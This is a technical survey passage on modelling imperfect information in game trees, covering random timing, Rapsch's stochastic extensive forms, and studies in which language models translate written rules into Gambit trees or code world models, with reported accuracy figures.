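In the original coin game, the organiser could ask both players at the same moment. This no longer works if the second player gets to guess only when the first has guessed correctly. Random times do not solve the problem exactly either, because the average times would have to satisfy the same two inequalities, but they can come close. The organiser can draw a whole number i from 1 to N − 1, each equally likely, and ask the first player at time i and the second at time i + 1. A player asked at time 1 must be first, and one asked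 at time N must be second. A player asked at any other time is equally likely to be first or second. With N = 101, neither player learns anything 98% of the time, and each player's expected payoff rises only from 0.5 to 0.505.

Jakobsen and colleagues show that turns in any game can be timed randomly so that the clock leaks as little information as desired, but the game may then take far too long. Suppose the distribution of a player's turn times differs by at most ε between points in the same information set. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player moves at most m times, the player can gain at most mε by using the clock. For some games, the time needed grows as a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with 1/ε at the top. With 1/ε = 10 and only two 2s below it, the tower already has 309 digits.

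The test rules out some troublesome examples in equilibrium theory. Kreps and Ramey's objection to consistent beliefs relied on one such game, and Jakobsen and colleagues report that these examples work only when the information sets have no order in time. They regard exact timeability as a natural restriction, like perfect recall. Their argument assumes that players have a sense of time. People do, but a program that has no clock and runs only when called could play the coin game as drawn.

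By Theorem 3.10 of Kovařík and colleagues, a classical tree comes from a factored-observation stochastic game exactly when it has perfect recall and an exact timing of one unit per move. Any other timeable tree meets this condition once the modeller adds dummy chance moves to fill the gaps, which at most squares the number of points. The coin game cannot be modelled this way because everyone in the model observes every transition, if only as the passing of time. The classical tree can represent the coin game because the observation histories behind information sets need not record such empty observations.

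### A lottery over trees

All the trees so far represent chance by a move of nature. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, removes nature from the tree. A stochastic extensive form has a separate tree of only the players' moves for each state ω, and a single lottery selects the tree. Corresponding points in different trees form a random move. For example, when Ann sees the bent coin and bets before Ben, "Ben's turn after Ann bets heads" is one random move, with one point in the tree for heads and another in the tree for tails.

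Players then have two kinds of information. Exogenous information concerns the lottery and specifies, for each random move, which events in Ω the player can recognise there. Endogenous information concerns the players' behaviour and groups together the random moves that a player cannot tell apart. The four versions of Ben's information in the earlier coin game now come from two independent choices:

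| | Ben cannot see Ann's bet | Ben sees Ann's bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben cannot see the coin** | One information set | Two, one for each bet |
| **Ben sees the coin** | Two, one for each side of the coin | Four |

The two kinds of information must be compatible, meaning that a player's exogenous information must be the same at all random moves in an endogenous information set. If Ben could see the coin only after Ann bet on heads, he could work out her bet from whether he saw the coin, so the two bets could not be in one endogenous information set. Similarly, two points with different available actions cannot be in one classical information set.

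Exogenous information can also change during play. In Rapsch's simplest example, one player chooses 1 or 2 and then chooses again, and there are two states. The game has three random moves, the first choice and the second choice after 1 or after 2. At each of them the player may or may not know the state, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. A player who knows the state at the first choice and forgets nothing must also know it at the second, which rules out three combinations. The remaining five are:

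- The player never learns the state.
- The player knows it from the start.
- The player learns it before the second choice in any case.
- The player learns it only after choosing 1.
- The player learns it only after choosing 2.

In the last two cases, the player may accept a worse first choice in order to learn the state.

A nature player would work equally well in such small games. Rapsch replaces it mainly to handle continuous time. Models in finance and engineering often use Brownian motion, a random path that fluctuates at every instant. The most general theory of game trees, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, cannot treat such a path as a series of moves by nature, because in continuous time the theory has a rigorous foundation only for outcomes that stay constant for stretches of time. In a stochastic extensive form, the lottery draws the whole path at once, and the players learn more of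 it as time passes. Their information need not correspond to a partition of Ω, because Rapsch represents it with the more general families of events used in probability theory.

This solves the problem for chance but not for the players. In the dissertation *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch (2025) shows that for a large class of these models, strategies lead to well-defined outcomes only if time is essentially well-ordered, which roughly means that each moment has a next one. Continuous time is not well-ordered, so Rapsch treats continuous-time games as limits of well-behaved ones.

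No path in a stochastic extensive form can pass through the same information set twice, which excludes the usual tree for the absent-minded driver. Rapsch instead uses Gilboa's version with two agents. Either agent may act first, so Gilboa's game has the same cycle as the coin game and therefore no exact timing. A driver with a watch might be able to tell the junctions apart.

### Building models from written rules

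People who want to analyse a game usually start with rules in ordinary language. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) tested whether language models could turn such rules into classical trees. Their system, GameInterpreter, first prompts the model for only the information sets, giving it worked examples of how to find them. It then prompts the model for the complete tree, written as code for the game theory software Gambit, and returns any error messages so the model can correct the code.

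The researchers wrote descriptions of 18 games, made five attempts at each and checked the trees by hand. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the separate step for information sets had these effects:

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect-information games correct at least once | 2 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Imperfect-information games correct all five times | 1 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
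| Perfect-information games correct at least once | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Perfect-information games correct all five times | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Both columns include error correction, so the difference between them comes from the extra step. The older GPT-4 went from translating 1 of the 11 imperfect-information games correctly to translating 9, while GPT-3.5 stayed at 1. GPT-4o translated Kuhn poker, the game with the most decision points, correctly in two of five attempts. Deng and colleagues also ran the system on 112 descriptions from an earlier study, almost all of small simultaneous-move games, and it translated every one correctly within two attempts.

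Writing out every point is impractical for large games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program that works more like a factored-observation stochastic game. Its functions compute the legal actions, the next state, each player's observations and the rewards. The model received the rules and records of five games played at random, and revised the program when tests against those records failed.

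Such a program contains no list of information sets. To choose a move, the playing algorithm needs examples of what the hidden situation might be, so Gemini also wrote an inference function that takes one player's observations and actions and proposes a complete history, including the chance moves. A test replays this history and checks that it produces the same observations and actions. A history that passes belongs to the player's current information set, at least under the program's version of the rules.

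The researchers tried ten games, five of them with imperfect information. On new games that Gemini had not used to write the code, the programs passed these shares of the tests:

| Game | Rules | Inferred histories |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto | 100% | 99% |
| Hand of war | 98% | 94% |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% |

The five practice records behind these results included the hidden cards and moves. When the records contained only what one player could see, the score for inferred histories fell to 97% in Leduc poker, 67% in bargaining and 10% in gin rummy. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the gin rummy result to the game's complicated scoring. Even so, in nine of the ten games, a player that used the generated programs to search ahead matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

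The replay test checks whether the inference function proposes histories from the player's information set, but not whether it proposes them with the right probabilities. In Kuhn poker, a function that always gave the opponent the Jack when the player held the Queen would pass every time, although the King is just as likely at the start.

Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a much smaller model to write such programs in one attempt. They used 23 games for training and seven others for testing, three of which had imperfect information. Training raised the average score over all tests from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. On the tests of inferred histories, the score rose only from 3.3% to 5.3%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Some of the small model's programs just returned the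 last action, with a comment that the full calculation was too difficult.

The replay test can also miss a mistake in the observation function. If a program for Kuhn poker wrongly showed both cards to player 1, an inferred history with the same two cards would reproduce that observation and pass. Every information set would then be too small. Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not detect such leaks and plan to add a check for them.
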